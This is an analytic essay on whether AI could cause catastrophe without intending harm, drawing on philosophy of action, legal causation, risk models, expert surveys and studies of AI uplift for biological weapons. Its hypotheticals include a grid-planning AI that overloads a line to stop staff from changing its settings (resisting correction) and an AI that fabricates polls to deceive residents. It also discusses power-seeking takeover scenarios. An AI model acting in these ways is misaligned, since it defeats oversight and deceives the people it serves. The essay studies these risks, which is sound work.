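# AI Catastrophe Without Intent: How It Could Happen and Whether Intent Matters for Risk

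## What it means for an AI to cause harm without intending it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write software, answer scientific questions and increasingly act without a person approving each step. Some researchers worry that such systems could contribute to disasters on the scale of mass death. Much of the research literature does not assume a machine that turns against people, as popular accounts usually do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that catastrophic risk from AI requires neither consciousness, hostility nor an explicit intention to harm. The paper is a conceptual analysis that traces possible routes to disaster but does not estimate their probability. Whether its argument is right depends partly on facts about technology and society, and partly on what "intention" means and whose intention is being considered.

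### Four ways to burn out a power line

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give a small example of unintended harm in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches very skilled people across a wide range of tasks. An AI agent running a power grid sends too much power down a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. The line burns out, causing a blackout. Small changes to this example would change the role of intent.

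Suppose first that the AI controls nothing. It is a forecasting program that prints tomorrow's expected demand, and an engineer reads the figure and sets the flows. The figure is too low, and the line burns out. The program has supplied one link in the chain, but it took no action on the grid, and a simple statistical forecaster represents no outcome that its figure is supposed to bring about. (A chatbot that gives the engineer advice is a less clear case, since it may well select its words for their effect on the reader.)

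Shah and colleagues describe an AI that operates a power grid and burns out a worn line because its model of the grid doesn't represent that line. They call this a mistake. Two different kinds of system could make it. One follows a fixed rule, such as sending more power east whenever eastern demand passes a threshold, and doesn't represent outcomes at all. The other is a planner, which predicts the results of several switching plans and picks the one that meets the evening's demand. Here, an act is *intentional* when a system represents an outcome and selects the act to bring that outcome about. By this definition, only the planner acts intentionally, although both systems burn out the line by mistake.

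With the maintenance record, the planner predicts that the line will probably fail after midnight. But its objective counts only the demand it meets before midnight, so it sends the power anyway. The plan would have worked just as well had the line survived, so the harm is a *side effect*, meaning a result of an intentional act that was neither the act's goal nor a means to it. Side effects can also be unforeseen, as when the planner lacked the record.

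Finally, the planner might overload the line to make it fail. The outage might be its goal, because a user has told it to black out the city. Or the outage might be a means of cutting off a control room whose staff are about to change the planner's settings, which the planner predicts would lower its score. Both cases are *intended harm*, even though in the second the planner need not value the outage for its own sake.

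An AI system can cause the same damage whether or not it intended harm, and the damage is easier to establish than what the system "knew." Shah and colleagues use that word very broadly. They count a harmful output as knowing when its cause lies in the system or its training and the system could in principle predict it, even if it cannot put that cause into words. The system meets this standard if researchers could train a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to detect the cause. By contrast, an AI that jokes about death to a user does not do harm knowingly if it has no way to tell that the user is at a funeral. A loan-scoring model biased against a minority group does harm knowingly by this standard, though few people would say that it aims at the harm. Finding information about a danger inside a system therefore does not settle whether the system intended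 anything, because the information may have played no part in selecting the act.

### One act under several descriptions

The planner that overloads the line by mistake acts intentionally but does not burn out the line intentionally. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a person's reason for acting. The question does not apply if the person truthfully answers "I did not know I was doing that." On her account, the same action has many descriptions, and a person may know of it under some and not others, so it can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another.

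Her illustration, reprinted in the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention*, is a man sawing a plank that belongs to Smith. He may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that he is sawing Smith's plank, even though these are the same action. In the same way, "meeting the evening's demand" and "burning out the line" can both describe what the planner did, but its act is intentional only under the first description.

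The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that a person can do something unintentionally, as long as the same movement is intentional under another description. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* discusses, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and alerts a burglar, all with one movement. He does not intend to alert the burglar, but he still does it, because he intentionally flips the switch. If a movement is not intentional under any description, Davidson does not count it as an action, just as a fire burning a log is not an action.

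"No intentional act" is a stronger condition than "no intended harm". Harm is unintended if it was neither the system's goal nor a means to it. The stronger condition requires that there be no description under which the system did what it did in order to bring something about. The simple forecaster and the fixed rule meet both conditions. The planner that lacks the maintenance record and the planner that has it but sends the power anyway meet only the weaker one. If a goal-directed AI could wreck a country while pursuing some harmless-sounding goal, that would show that catastrophe does not require intended harm, but it would not show whether systems that pursue no goals could cause one.

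Philosophers disagree about how to describe harm that an agent foresees but does not aim at. Anscombe imagined a man pumping water into a house's cistern after someone else has poisoned the source. The man knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. Anscombe held that this reply falls outside the range of answers she had used to define intentional action. In contrast, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes a paid pumper as poisoning the household intentionally, even though he neither intends nor desires the harm. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century moral philosopher, went further and defined intention so that a person intends every foreseen consequence of a voluntary act, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*.

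Under Sidgwick's definition, the planner that expects the line to fail intends the failure. People using different definitions could therefore agree about every fact of an AI disaster and still disagree about whether the AI intended it. The narrower definition, which counts only goals and chosen means as intended, distinguishes between two systems that behave differently, one whose plan would work just as well without the harm and one whose plan would fail without it.

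### Consciousness, malice and blame

This notion of an intentional act does not refer to experience. Anscombe opposed the idea that an intention is a conscious episode. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, summarises her argument that the inner event can occur without the intention, since a person could say inwardly "I hereby intend to be honest" as a joke. An AI that prints a sentence about its intentions may likewise not have them. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an optimisation procedure can rank actions without anything like human motivation.

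Anscombe's account of intention gives some support to the view that machines cannot intend anything. It ties intentional action to a special knowledge that people have of what they are doing, which they don't get by watching themselves, and it is doubtful that any AI has such knowledge. But if machines cannot intend anything, every AI catastrophe lacks intent on the AI's part by definition, whatever the evidence about any particular system. A less demanding notion of intent requires only that a system represent an outcome and select an act because of it. This is closer to Davidson's account, in which an agent's desires and beliefs cause the action. Some machines satisfy the less demanding notion and others don't, and experimenters and courts have their own ways of testing for it.

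An AI can intend to deceive people without malice. Shah and colleagues describe an AI that helps to plan a city and settles on one layout for every neighbourhood. It fabricates polls showing public support and hides the complaints, while "believing" that residents would agree if they knew better. The AI chooses deception as a means to its goal, so the deception is intentional, but the AI is not hostile to the residents.

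Moral responsibility and intent can each exist without the other. As Speaks notes, people may hold someone responsible for effects that the person did not intend but should have known about. A utility manager who never connected the maintenance records to the grid AI could be to blame for the outage. A machine might also select an act for the sake of a harmful result, yet not be something that anyone can sensibly blame. Anscombe rejected the view that people are always equally responsible for what they intend and what they merely foresee, but she did not think that harm is excused just because it was foreseen rather than intended. In her pamphlet against an honorary degree for President Truman, part of which the University of Notre Dame essay reprints, she wrote that careful attacks on munitions factories are not murder even though they are certain to kill some innocent people. She added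 that such attacks become murder if the attackers are unscrupulous in considering the possibilities.

### Whose intent

Showing that an AI did not intend a harm does not show that no one intended it. In the pump example, someone else poisoned the water. If nobody had told the man pumping that the water was poisoned, he would still kill the household, but he would intend only to fill the cistern, while the poisoner would intend the deaths. Similarly, if a saboteur falsifies the maintenance records so that the grid AI overloads the line, the saboteur intends the harm even though the AI does not.

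The missing intent might come from several people or organisations. A user may have a harmful aim that the AI serves by doing exactly as instructed, which Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish from an AI departing from human wishes. Developers may have written an objective that leaves out everything after midnight when they only wanted a cheap and reliable grid. A utility may postpone repairs because its budget is tight, and a regulator may accept the delay. Each decision might look reasonable to the person who made it. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an organisation can produce dangerous outcomes without a malicious individual or a misaligned AI (one pursuing aims its developers did not want).

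For people, "without intent" is a useful condition only if it means that no one intended harm. People intentionally design, train, sell and switch on every AI system, so any AI catastrophe would involve some intentional acts.

For a catastrophe to count as intended, a harmful intention must also explain how it came about. Davidson imagined a man who shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. Davidson asked whether the man killed his enemy intentionally, and most people hesitate to say so. Similarly, a company might employ a saboteur and suffer an unrelated accident.

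### Catastrophe and existential catastrophe

A *catastrophe* is harm on the scale of mass death or the breakdown of essential systems, from which recovery may be possible. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to recover or to shape its future. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly defined existential outcomes as those that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He wrote that a world war with conventional weapons would be horrible but "endurable," meaning that humanity could eventually recover.

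Defining catastrophe as extinction alone is simple but does not work well. Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so what matters is premature extinction. Humanity could also survive and still lose any future worth having. Sienicki and Sienicki list two endpoints besides extinction: a collapse of civilisation from which survivors can never rebuild, and permanent disempowerment, in which people live on, perhaps in comfort, but have lost any realistic way of influencing where civilisation goes.

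The same authors separate the probabilities. Let *C* be a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, *E* an existential catastrophe, and *Q* the probability that humanity avoids every existential endpoint once *C* has happened. Then

P(*E*) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(*E* without *C*).

The last term covers existential outcomes that arrive without any acute disaster, such as a gradual and irreversible handover of decisions to machines. The formula follows from the rules of probability and does not give the size of its terms, but it does show where intent could affect the risk. In an invented example, an accident and a deliberate attack each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, but *Q* is 99.9 per cent after the accident and 90 per cent after the attack, because the attacker keeps hunting for survivors. The attack then contributes a hundred times as much existential risk as the accident.

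Whether real accidents and attacks differ in this way is disputed. People live all over the planet, and some depend little on modern infrastructure, which is a reason to think an accident would leave survivors able to rebuild. But gradual disempowerment might become permanent without anything trying to make it so. The answer for catastrophe may therefore not apply to existential catastrophe.

Could an AI system cause or contribute to either kind of outcome without acting intentionally, and could this happen without any human or machine intending the harm? If intent is not necessary, does it still matter because it makes the worst outcomes more likely or calls for different safeguards?

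## How an AI adds to risk as one link in a causal chain

In the power-grid example, the forecasting program controlled nothing, but its low forecast led the engineer to overload the line. An AI could contribute to a catastrophe in the same way, by supplying one step in a sequence that people or other machines complete. To estimate how much the AI adds to the risk, we can list the steps and estimate how likely each one is, given that the earlier ones have happened.

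*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps sequences of this kind for six risks, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Each map runs from a hazard to an event and its consequences. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model's knowledge of biology, which could equally serve medical research. The event is the release of a harmful agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin treats intent as a separate property of each risk, and avoids the common term "threat modelling" because some AI risks have no clear threat actor.

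Suppose that a route to catastrophe has three steps and that all of them must happen. Then

P(catastrophe by this route) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2).

The steps don't have to be independent, because each probability is conditional on the previous steps. An AI adds to the risk if it raises any of these probabilities without lowering the others enough to compensate.

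Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying scores for a system's capability, autonomy, access and other properties to estimate its risk. A system that scored zero for autonomy would then be rated as posing no risk, although a person could still act on what it wrote. Multiplying probabilities makes sense for the steps of one route to harm because every step has to happen, but a system can be dangerous without having every dangerous property.

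### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Each year, 20 people seek a weapon that could kill on a large scale. Of these, 1 per cent get a workable design, 5 per cent of those with a design build the weapon, and 10 per cent of those who build it cause mass harm. The expected number of events per year is

20 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.001,

or one every thousand years on average. Then a chatbot appears that raises the share who get a workable design to 10 per cent. If nothing else changes, the expected number rises to 0.01, or one per century. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one event goes from about 5 per cent to about 39 per cent, assuming that events happen independently and at a steady rate.

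The 20 people supply all the harmful intent in this calculation, and it is counted as the number of people who start. The chatbot's intent has no term of its own. The same answer has the same effect on the design step whether the chatbot gives it to arm a murderer or because it answers every chemistry question. An AI that was trying to get the weapon built might do more, such as helping with every step and trying again after each failure, but this would appear as higher probabilities for those steps.

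The building step, which the chatbot leaves unchanged, limits how much harm better designs can do. Of every 20 people with a design, 19 never build the weapon. Even if the chatbot gave all 20 seekers a perfect design, the expected number of events would be only 0.1 a year. If the chatbot also helped with building, that would multiply the effect of its help with design.

| Invented case | Seekers per year | Get a design | Build the weapon | Cause mass harm | Expected events per year |
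|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | 1% | 5% | 10% | 0.001 |
| AI helps with design | 20 | 10% | 5% | 10% | 0.01 |
| Everyone gets a design | 20 | 100% | 5% | 10% | 0.1 |
| AI helps with design and building | 20 | 10% | 50% | 10% | 0.1 |
| AI helps with design, but the newcomers are less skilled | 20 | 10% | 0.95% | 10% | 0.0019 |

The last row drops the assumption that nothing else changes. People who can get a design without AI are probably unusually skilled, which would also help them build the weapon. Suppose they still succeed 5 per cent of the time, but the additional people who get a design from the chatbot succeed only 0.5 per cent of the time. There are then ten times as many designs, but the risk slightly less than doubles. The assumption could also fail in the other direction, if more than 20 people tried because the design step was easier.

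AI can also make a step less likely. If an AI screening system helped suppliers spot suspicious orders, and so cut the share of people with the design who build the weapon from 5 to 0.5 per cent, it would exactly cancel the chatbot's tenfold effect in the second row.

Researchers have begun to build models of this kind using estimates instead of invented numbers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from attackers who use little or no AI. It then estimates the *uplift*, which is how much using AI increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with using the other tools available. Experts judge how much each factor would change given an AI model's test results, and a computer simulation calculates how uncertain the total is as a result of their uncertainty.

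*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the same method to cyberattacks. It estimates the expected annual loss from the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage per success. AI might make each attack more likely to succeed, allow more attacks, or let attackers target larger and better-defended victims. The results depend heavily on the experts' judgement. Experiments that measure uplift directly, such as those on weapons, can replace only some of that judgement.

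### Combining the routes

A route to catastrophe can also begin without anyone wanting to cause harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI controlling dangerous equipment encounters 1,000 unfamiliar situations a year and makes a serious error in one of every thousand. Its operators miss one in a hundred of these errors, and one in ten missed errors leads to a catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes is 0.001 a year, the same as for the weapon route before the chatbot appeared. The calculation has the same form, but it starts with the number of unfamiliar situations instead of the number of people who want to cause harm.

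Expected numbers of events from different routes can be added as long as each event is counted only once. Probabilities need more care, because two routes might both lead to catastrophe in the same year. For routes *X* and *Y*,

P(*X* or *Y*) = P(*X*) + P(*Y*) − P(*X* and *Y*).

If each route has a 1 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe this year, and there is a 0.2 per cent chance that both will, the chance that at least one will is 1.8 per cent. Routes can also affect each other's steps. Sienicki and Sienicki note that competition between developers may weaken safeguards, and that a badly run organisation may give people or machines access they should not have. Either problem could make both an attack and an accident more likely, which an analyst who studied each route alone might miss.

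### Causes and risk factors

Courts usually start with a past harm and ask what caused it. In English-speaking countries, their main test is the *but-for* test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* discusses a well-known problem for this test, in which two fires, each large enough to destroy a house, join and burn it down. Removing either fire would not have saved the house, so by the but-for test neither fire caused the loss, but courts reject that conclusion.

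Suppose an attacker asks two chatbots for the same missing piece of a design, and both supply it. The attack would have gone ahead even if one of them had refused, so neither passes the but-for test. Some legal theorists prefer a test that counts something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm. Each chatbot's answer forms such a set with the attacker's skill and materials, so both answers count as causes.

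Estimates of uplift have a similar problem. Withdrawing one of the two chatbots would not reduce the risk, so each developer could truthfully claim that its product adds nothing, even if the two products together add a great deal. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* avoids this by comparing attackers who use AI with attackers who make little or no use of it, which measures the combined contribution of all available AI systems. But a developer deciding whether to release another model would also want to know how much it adds to the systems already on the market. Both comparisons are valid, but they can give very different answers.

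Something can also pass the but-for test without having added to the risk. In an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the legal philosopher Tony Honoré describes a person who wrongfully delays a passenger, who then has to take a later plane that crashes. The passenger would have lived but for the delay. But given what was known at the time, the delay did not noticeably raise the chance of dying in a crash. If a faulty booking program had caused the delay, the crash would be no reason to think booking programs dangerous. The chatbot in the worked example, by contrast, adds to the risk every year, including the many years without an attack.

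Even where the but-for test gives the right answer, that answer may be impossible to prove. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of someone who wrongfully destroys the life preserver on a tugboat, after which a crewman falls overboard and drowns. To apply the test, a court would have to know whether anyone would have thrown the preserver in time and whether the crewman could have reached it. Some courts and theorists ask instead whether the harm would have been less likely without the defendant's act. After an attack in which the attacker used AI, it would probably be easier to determine whether the AI made the harm more likely than whether the attacker would have failed without it. The change in likelihood is also closer to what the risk calculation measures.

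AI might also affect the risk without playing a part in any particular attack or accident. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential *risk factor*. This is a situation or event that may not be an existential risk itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or reduces people's ability to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers. Humanity would probably survive the war, but it could lead countries to use or develop nuclear and biological weapons.

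The added risk is again found by multiplying how much AI raises the chance of an event, such as a war, by how much that event raises the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe in a given year is 10 per cent if there is a great-power war and 0.1 per cent if there is not. If AI raises the chance of war that year from 1 to 1.5 per cent, and affects the risk in no other way, the chance of a catastrophe rises by about a quarter, from about 0.20 to about 0.25 per cent, even though no AI has helped to build or launch a weapon.

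Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe several such paths, starting from AI that existed or was being developed in 2022. An AI arms race could increase tension between nuclear powers and encourage developers to neglect safety. The systems that choose what people see on social media could spread misinformation and deepen political divisions, which would make it harder to organise vaccinations in a pandemic or pass laws on climate change. In the second case, AI would weaken the response to a disaster it may not have caused, so it could make recovery less likely without raising the chance of the disaster itself.

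The argument shows that these paths are possible, but not how much any of them adds to the total risk. Some of the effects are well documented, but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not estimate how strongly one leads to the next, and they deliberately leave out AI's benefits. A path with many weak connections might add almost nothing to the total risk. The distinction between a link and a risk factor is also not sharp. Their map of risk factors, for example, includes a direct connection from AI to biological risk, through the deliberate use of AI to engineer pathogens.

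### When a person makes the final choice

In the worked example, every attack ends with a person's decision to use the weapon. Honoré and his fellow legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that such a voluntary act usually breaks the causal chain. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 12 Hart and Honoré, selections from Causation in the Law* illustrates their view with a forest fire. If a breeze spreads the flames, the person who started the fire still caused the damage. But if someone else pours petrol on the flames, and the forest would not have burned otherwise, the second person caused the damage instead. By this reasoning, the attacker caused the deaths, not the chatbot that supplied the design.

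Hart and Honoré allowed two exceptions. One covers people who provide an opportunity that others are known to exploit, as when someone leaves a car unlocked where theft is common. The other covers people who give someone else a reason to act, for example by bribery, advice or persuasion. A company that released a model knowing that people commonly misused such models might fall under the first exception. A chatbot that talked a user into an attack would be closer to the second, if the rule applied to machines at all.

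The rule fails as a guide to prediction. Honoré distinguished using causes to predict events from using them to explain events and assign responsibility, and he wrote that the "breaks" in a chain are not physical gaps in the course of events. In his example, someone wrongfully blocks a path, forcing a walker onto a more dangerous route beside a canal, and a passer-by throws the walker in. Most people would blame the passer-by for the injury, even though blocking the path made an injury more likely. Voluntary acts can also be fairly predictable in large numbers. An insurer can forecast how many unlocked cars thieves will take without knowing what any particular thief will decide.

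Glanville Williams, a criminal lawyer who defended a version of the rule, accepted this point. According to *Novus Actus and Beyond* (*Cambridge Law Journal*, 2021), he wrote that the rule was not "a scientific theory about the universe" and that people study the causes of human behaviour. He wanted the rule to govern responsibility.

Lawyers disagree about whether it works even there. The same article supports the philosopher Joel Feinberg's alternative, that the more expectable a person's reaction is, the less likely it is to break the causal connection. The article applies this to the case of a woman who poured acid over a sleeping man. He was left in constant pain, and after his doctors ruled out improvement, he obtained euthanasia in Belgium. The trial judge ruled that there was no murder case to answer, but the Court of Appeal sent the charge to a jury, which convicted her only of causing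 grievous bodily harm with intent. The article concludes that she did cause his death, because only overwhelming pressure could have led him to choose euthanasia, and she had created that pressure.

Feinberg's test is harder to apply to an AI system with a hundred million users. Any given user may be very unlikely to turn an answer into a weapon, even though at least one of them is likely to do so. Whether the misuse was "expectable" then depends on whether we consider the single conversation or the decision to release the system.

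Courts often hold people responsible for results they intended, even when the results came about in a way nobody could have foreseen. Intent can therefore extend blame further along a causal chain without making the chain more likely to be completed.

Whether an AI developer is liable also depends on the purpose of the law. Moore reports in the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that economists who see liability as a way to encourage efficient precautions tend to count an activity as a cause if it raised the probability of the harm that occurred. On that view, a later voluntary act does not by itself free the developer from liability, and legislators can adopt or reject the same position by statute. Someone who thinks the law should punish or compensate only for harm a person really caused has reason to resist this view. The dispute does not affect risk estimates, because the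 attacker's choice is one more step with a probability.

### How researchers have divided the risk

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent 135 researchers in AI safety and governance a survey about which routes to AI catastrophe were most likely, and 75 replied. The results, published in 2021, predate ChatGPT and are now mainly of historical interest. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category.

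In three of the scenarios, AI systems pursued the wrong goals. A single superintelligent system might take over the world, many systems might seek influence and then fail catastrophically, or systems might pursue goals that were easy to measure instead of what people cared about. The other two scenarios were a war that developments in AI had made worse and deliberate misuse of AI outside such a war. The median answer was between 10 and 12.5 per cent for each of the five scenarios and 20 per cent for "other".

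Respondents disagreed strongly despite these similar medians. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70 per cent or more, while 96 per cent of respondents gave at least one scenario 10 per cent or less. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The median respondent put a total of 50 per cent on the three scenarios in which AI systems pursued the wrong goals. The survey had no direct question about intent, and its scenarios cannot be sorted neatly by intent. In the war scenario, for instance, deliberate human acts were the immediate cause, but an AI that pursues an easily measured goal may act intentionally without intending harm.

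A larger survey in 2023 asked AI researchers for the total probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer among the 1,321 who responded was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

The newest figures cover a shorter period and use a much lower threshold of harm. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks over the next five years. They counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society. Assuming no additional efforts to reduce the risks, the experts gave an average probability of 21.0 per cent to catastrophe from people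 using AI for weapons and cyberattacks, and 12.8 per cent to catastrophe from false information that AI systems generate or spread inadvertently. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, produced much lower estimates, between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030.

The highest figure, 21.5 per cent, was for AI with dangerous capabilities, a category that covers misuse, misalignment and accidents, so an expert who expected only accidents could have given the same answer as one who expected only attacks. The category also overlaps with the weapons category, since an AI that helped someone make a bioweapon could belong in both, and the survey did not ask for the probability that at least one of the 24 catastrophes would happen. Subtracting the weapons figure from this one would therefore not give the probability of a catastrophe that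 nobody intended.

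## AI that helps people who want a weapon of mass destruction

Misuse is the most obvious way an AI could contribute to a catastrophe it does not intend. The AI gives a person who intends harm some of the ability to cause it, as the chatbot in the worked example did when it gave would-be attackers a workable design. The added danger depends on how much real systems help, and most attempts to measure this concern biological weapons, partly because a contagious pathogen could kill far more people than its maker could reach directly.

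### Capability without a strategy

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that AI could permanently take power from humanity. He focuses on systems with three properties. *Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, engineering or persuasion. *Agentic planning* means making and carrying out plans to pursue objectives, using a model of the world. *Strategic awareness* means that this model is reasonably accurate about the effects of gaining and keeping power over people. A system with all three would tend to seek power, because power helps with almost any objective, and it would resist attempts to stop it.

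The three properties need not all belong to the machine. Imagine a "planning zombie", an AI that performs any task brilliantly but has no strategy of its own. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips decides to turn all available matter, including people, into paperclips. A planning zombie would never decide this, but a power-hungry user could make the strategic decisions for it. The user would break a takeover into steps, make the judgement calls at critical moments, keep the operation hidden and run more copies of the AI as the takeover succeeded. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, worked this way on a small scale. It had no aims of its own and relied on years of human planning and intelligence.

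If great capability arrives before planning and awareness do, then this danger arrives before the one that worries Carlsmith. By late 2026 that order of events looks doubtful. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the AI company's newest model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. Work on that scale takes a good deal of planning. But the argument doesn't depend on the order. An obedient system that plans well is at least as useful to an attacker as one that can't plan, and it still needs no hostile aim of its own. (If it chose its steps because they led to the deaths its user had asked for, it would intend harm under the definition used here. If it answered a string of innocent-looking chemistry questions, it would not.)

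One objection is that a planning zombie and its user together form an agent with all three properties, so the example only divides Carlsmith's dangerous agent between a machine and a person. That is fair, but the division changes what other people can do about it. Police and access rules already work on human beings, whereas nobody has fully solved the technical problem of controlling a machine's goals. An outsider might also notice the person and machine exchanging instructions, though this may be hard to detect when someone runs a downloaded model on a private computer. A firmer limit is that one person can direct only so many systems at once, but this is also a reason to expect less harm from a directed system than from an autonomous one.

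Others argue that this risk is not new, since governments have long regulated "dual-use" technologies such as pathogens, nuclear materials and hacking tools, which can also serve people who mean harm. Defenders of the argument answer that AI covers far more fields than any of these, that anyone who has a copy can easily make another, and that the systems keep improving. Textbooks are also easy to copy, however, and breadth probably matters more to the size of the risk, because the effects of helping with several steps of an attack multiply. An AI can also respond to a user's particular difficulty. *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety* (Tabarrok, 2026) compares reading the manual for a washing machine with having a tutor who helps to fix each problem as it comes up.

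It is less clear that a person with such a tool could cause an existential catastrophe. Permanent control of the world by one person would qualify, even if everyone else survived, but it requires an AI that can defeat every rival, including those with their own AI. Someone who obtained a single weapon of mass destruction would be in a much weaker position, and the existing evidence is about that case.

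### Thousands of poisons on a computer

In an early demonstration in 2022, Urbina and colleagues used an AI system designed to propose medicines to propose poisons instead. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system generated thousands of possible chemical warfare agents, some potentially deadlier than known ones. *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, an article in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, gives the output as 40,000 molecules in six hours.

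The researchers supplied the purpose, while the model scored molecules and had no representation of anyone being poisoned. Its ability to recognise toxic molecules made it dangerous, but chemists need that same ability to avoid them.

The demonstration is much weaker evidence of how many attacks such a model would cause. The 40,000 molecules were designs that were only predicted to be deadly, and an attacker would still have to make one and expose people to it. Lethal chemical agents were already known before 2022, so a longer list helps only an attacker who needed more designs. In the worked example, 95 per cent of the people seeking a weapon could not build it even with a perfect design.

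### Novices in the laboratory

General-purpose chatbots might also help with the building. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading chatbots of the time, and 76 to use the internet alone. The chatbots ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous content. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance in an equipped laboratory on tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they worked towards is not known to cause disease.

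Four people with chatbots (5.2 per cent) and five without them (6.6 per cent) completed the core tasks. Chatbots therefore made no detectable difference to the main result, but with only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

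Other measurements suggest that the chatbots helped somewhat. People who had them got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Of these people, 69 per cent succeeded in keeping human cells alive and growing, compared with 55 per cent of those without chatbots, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a slight hindrance and more than a doubling, but a tenfold effect, like the one in the invented example, looks implausible for novices using the models of mid-2025.

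The results are very different for biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with access to chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The comparison with experts favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI. The chatbots alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available.

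Chatbots helped a lot on paper but little in the laboratory. A common explanation is *tacit knowledge*, the skill that people acquire by doing laboratory work and can't easily get from text. Two findings from the laboratory trial fit this explanation. Participants in both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, and those who used chatbots most were no better at growing cells.

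However, some of the advice was wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis of the trial's transcripts and notebooks by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. For one task, which involved assembling DNA, the original analysis counted 56 people in the chatbot group as having asked for the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, so most seemed to have failed at the hands-on part. But the notebooks showed that just 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked. The success rate for the hands-on part may therefore have been as high as 41 per cent, about twice what the original count implied.

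Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, so a repeat of the trial might find more uplift. It is uncertain how much more. Some of the people who chose the wrong materials would have failed anyway, and the 41 per cent figure covers only the chatbot group, so it gives no comparison with people who had only the internet.

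Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that inexperience is a weak safeguard because the simplest way to misuse biology requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this some support, since more than half of the novices without a chatbot learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard. But fewer than one in fourteen completed the core sequence, so combining several skills is much harder than learning one.

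### What still limits an attacker

Even the few who finished would have had more to do before they could hurt anyone. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and split it into separate tasks. An attacker would have to find the money, equipment and materials, carry out the whole sequence without attracting attention, and then produce and release something that spread or killed. The trial did not measure whether participants could do these things. Some of these steps depend on other people, such as suppliers of synthetic DNA, who can check their customers and refuse suspicious orders.

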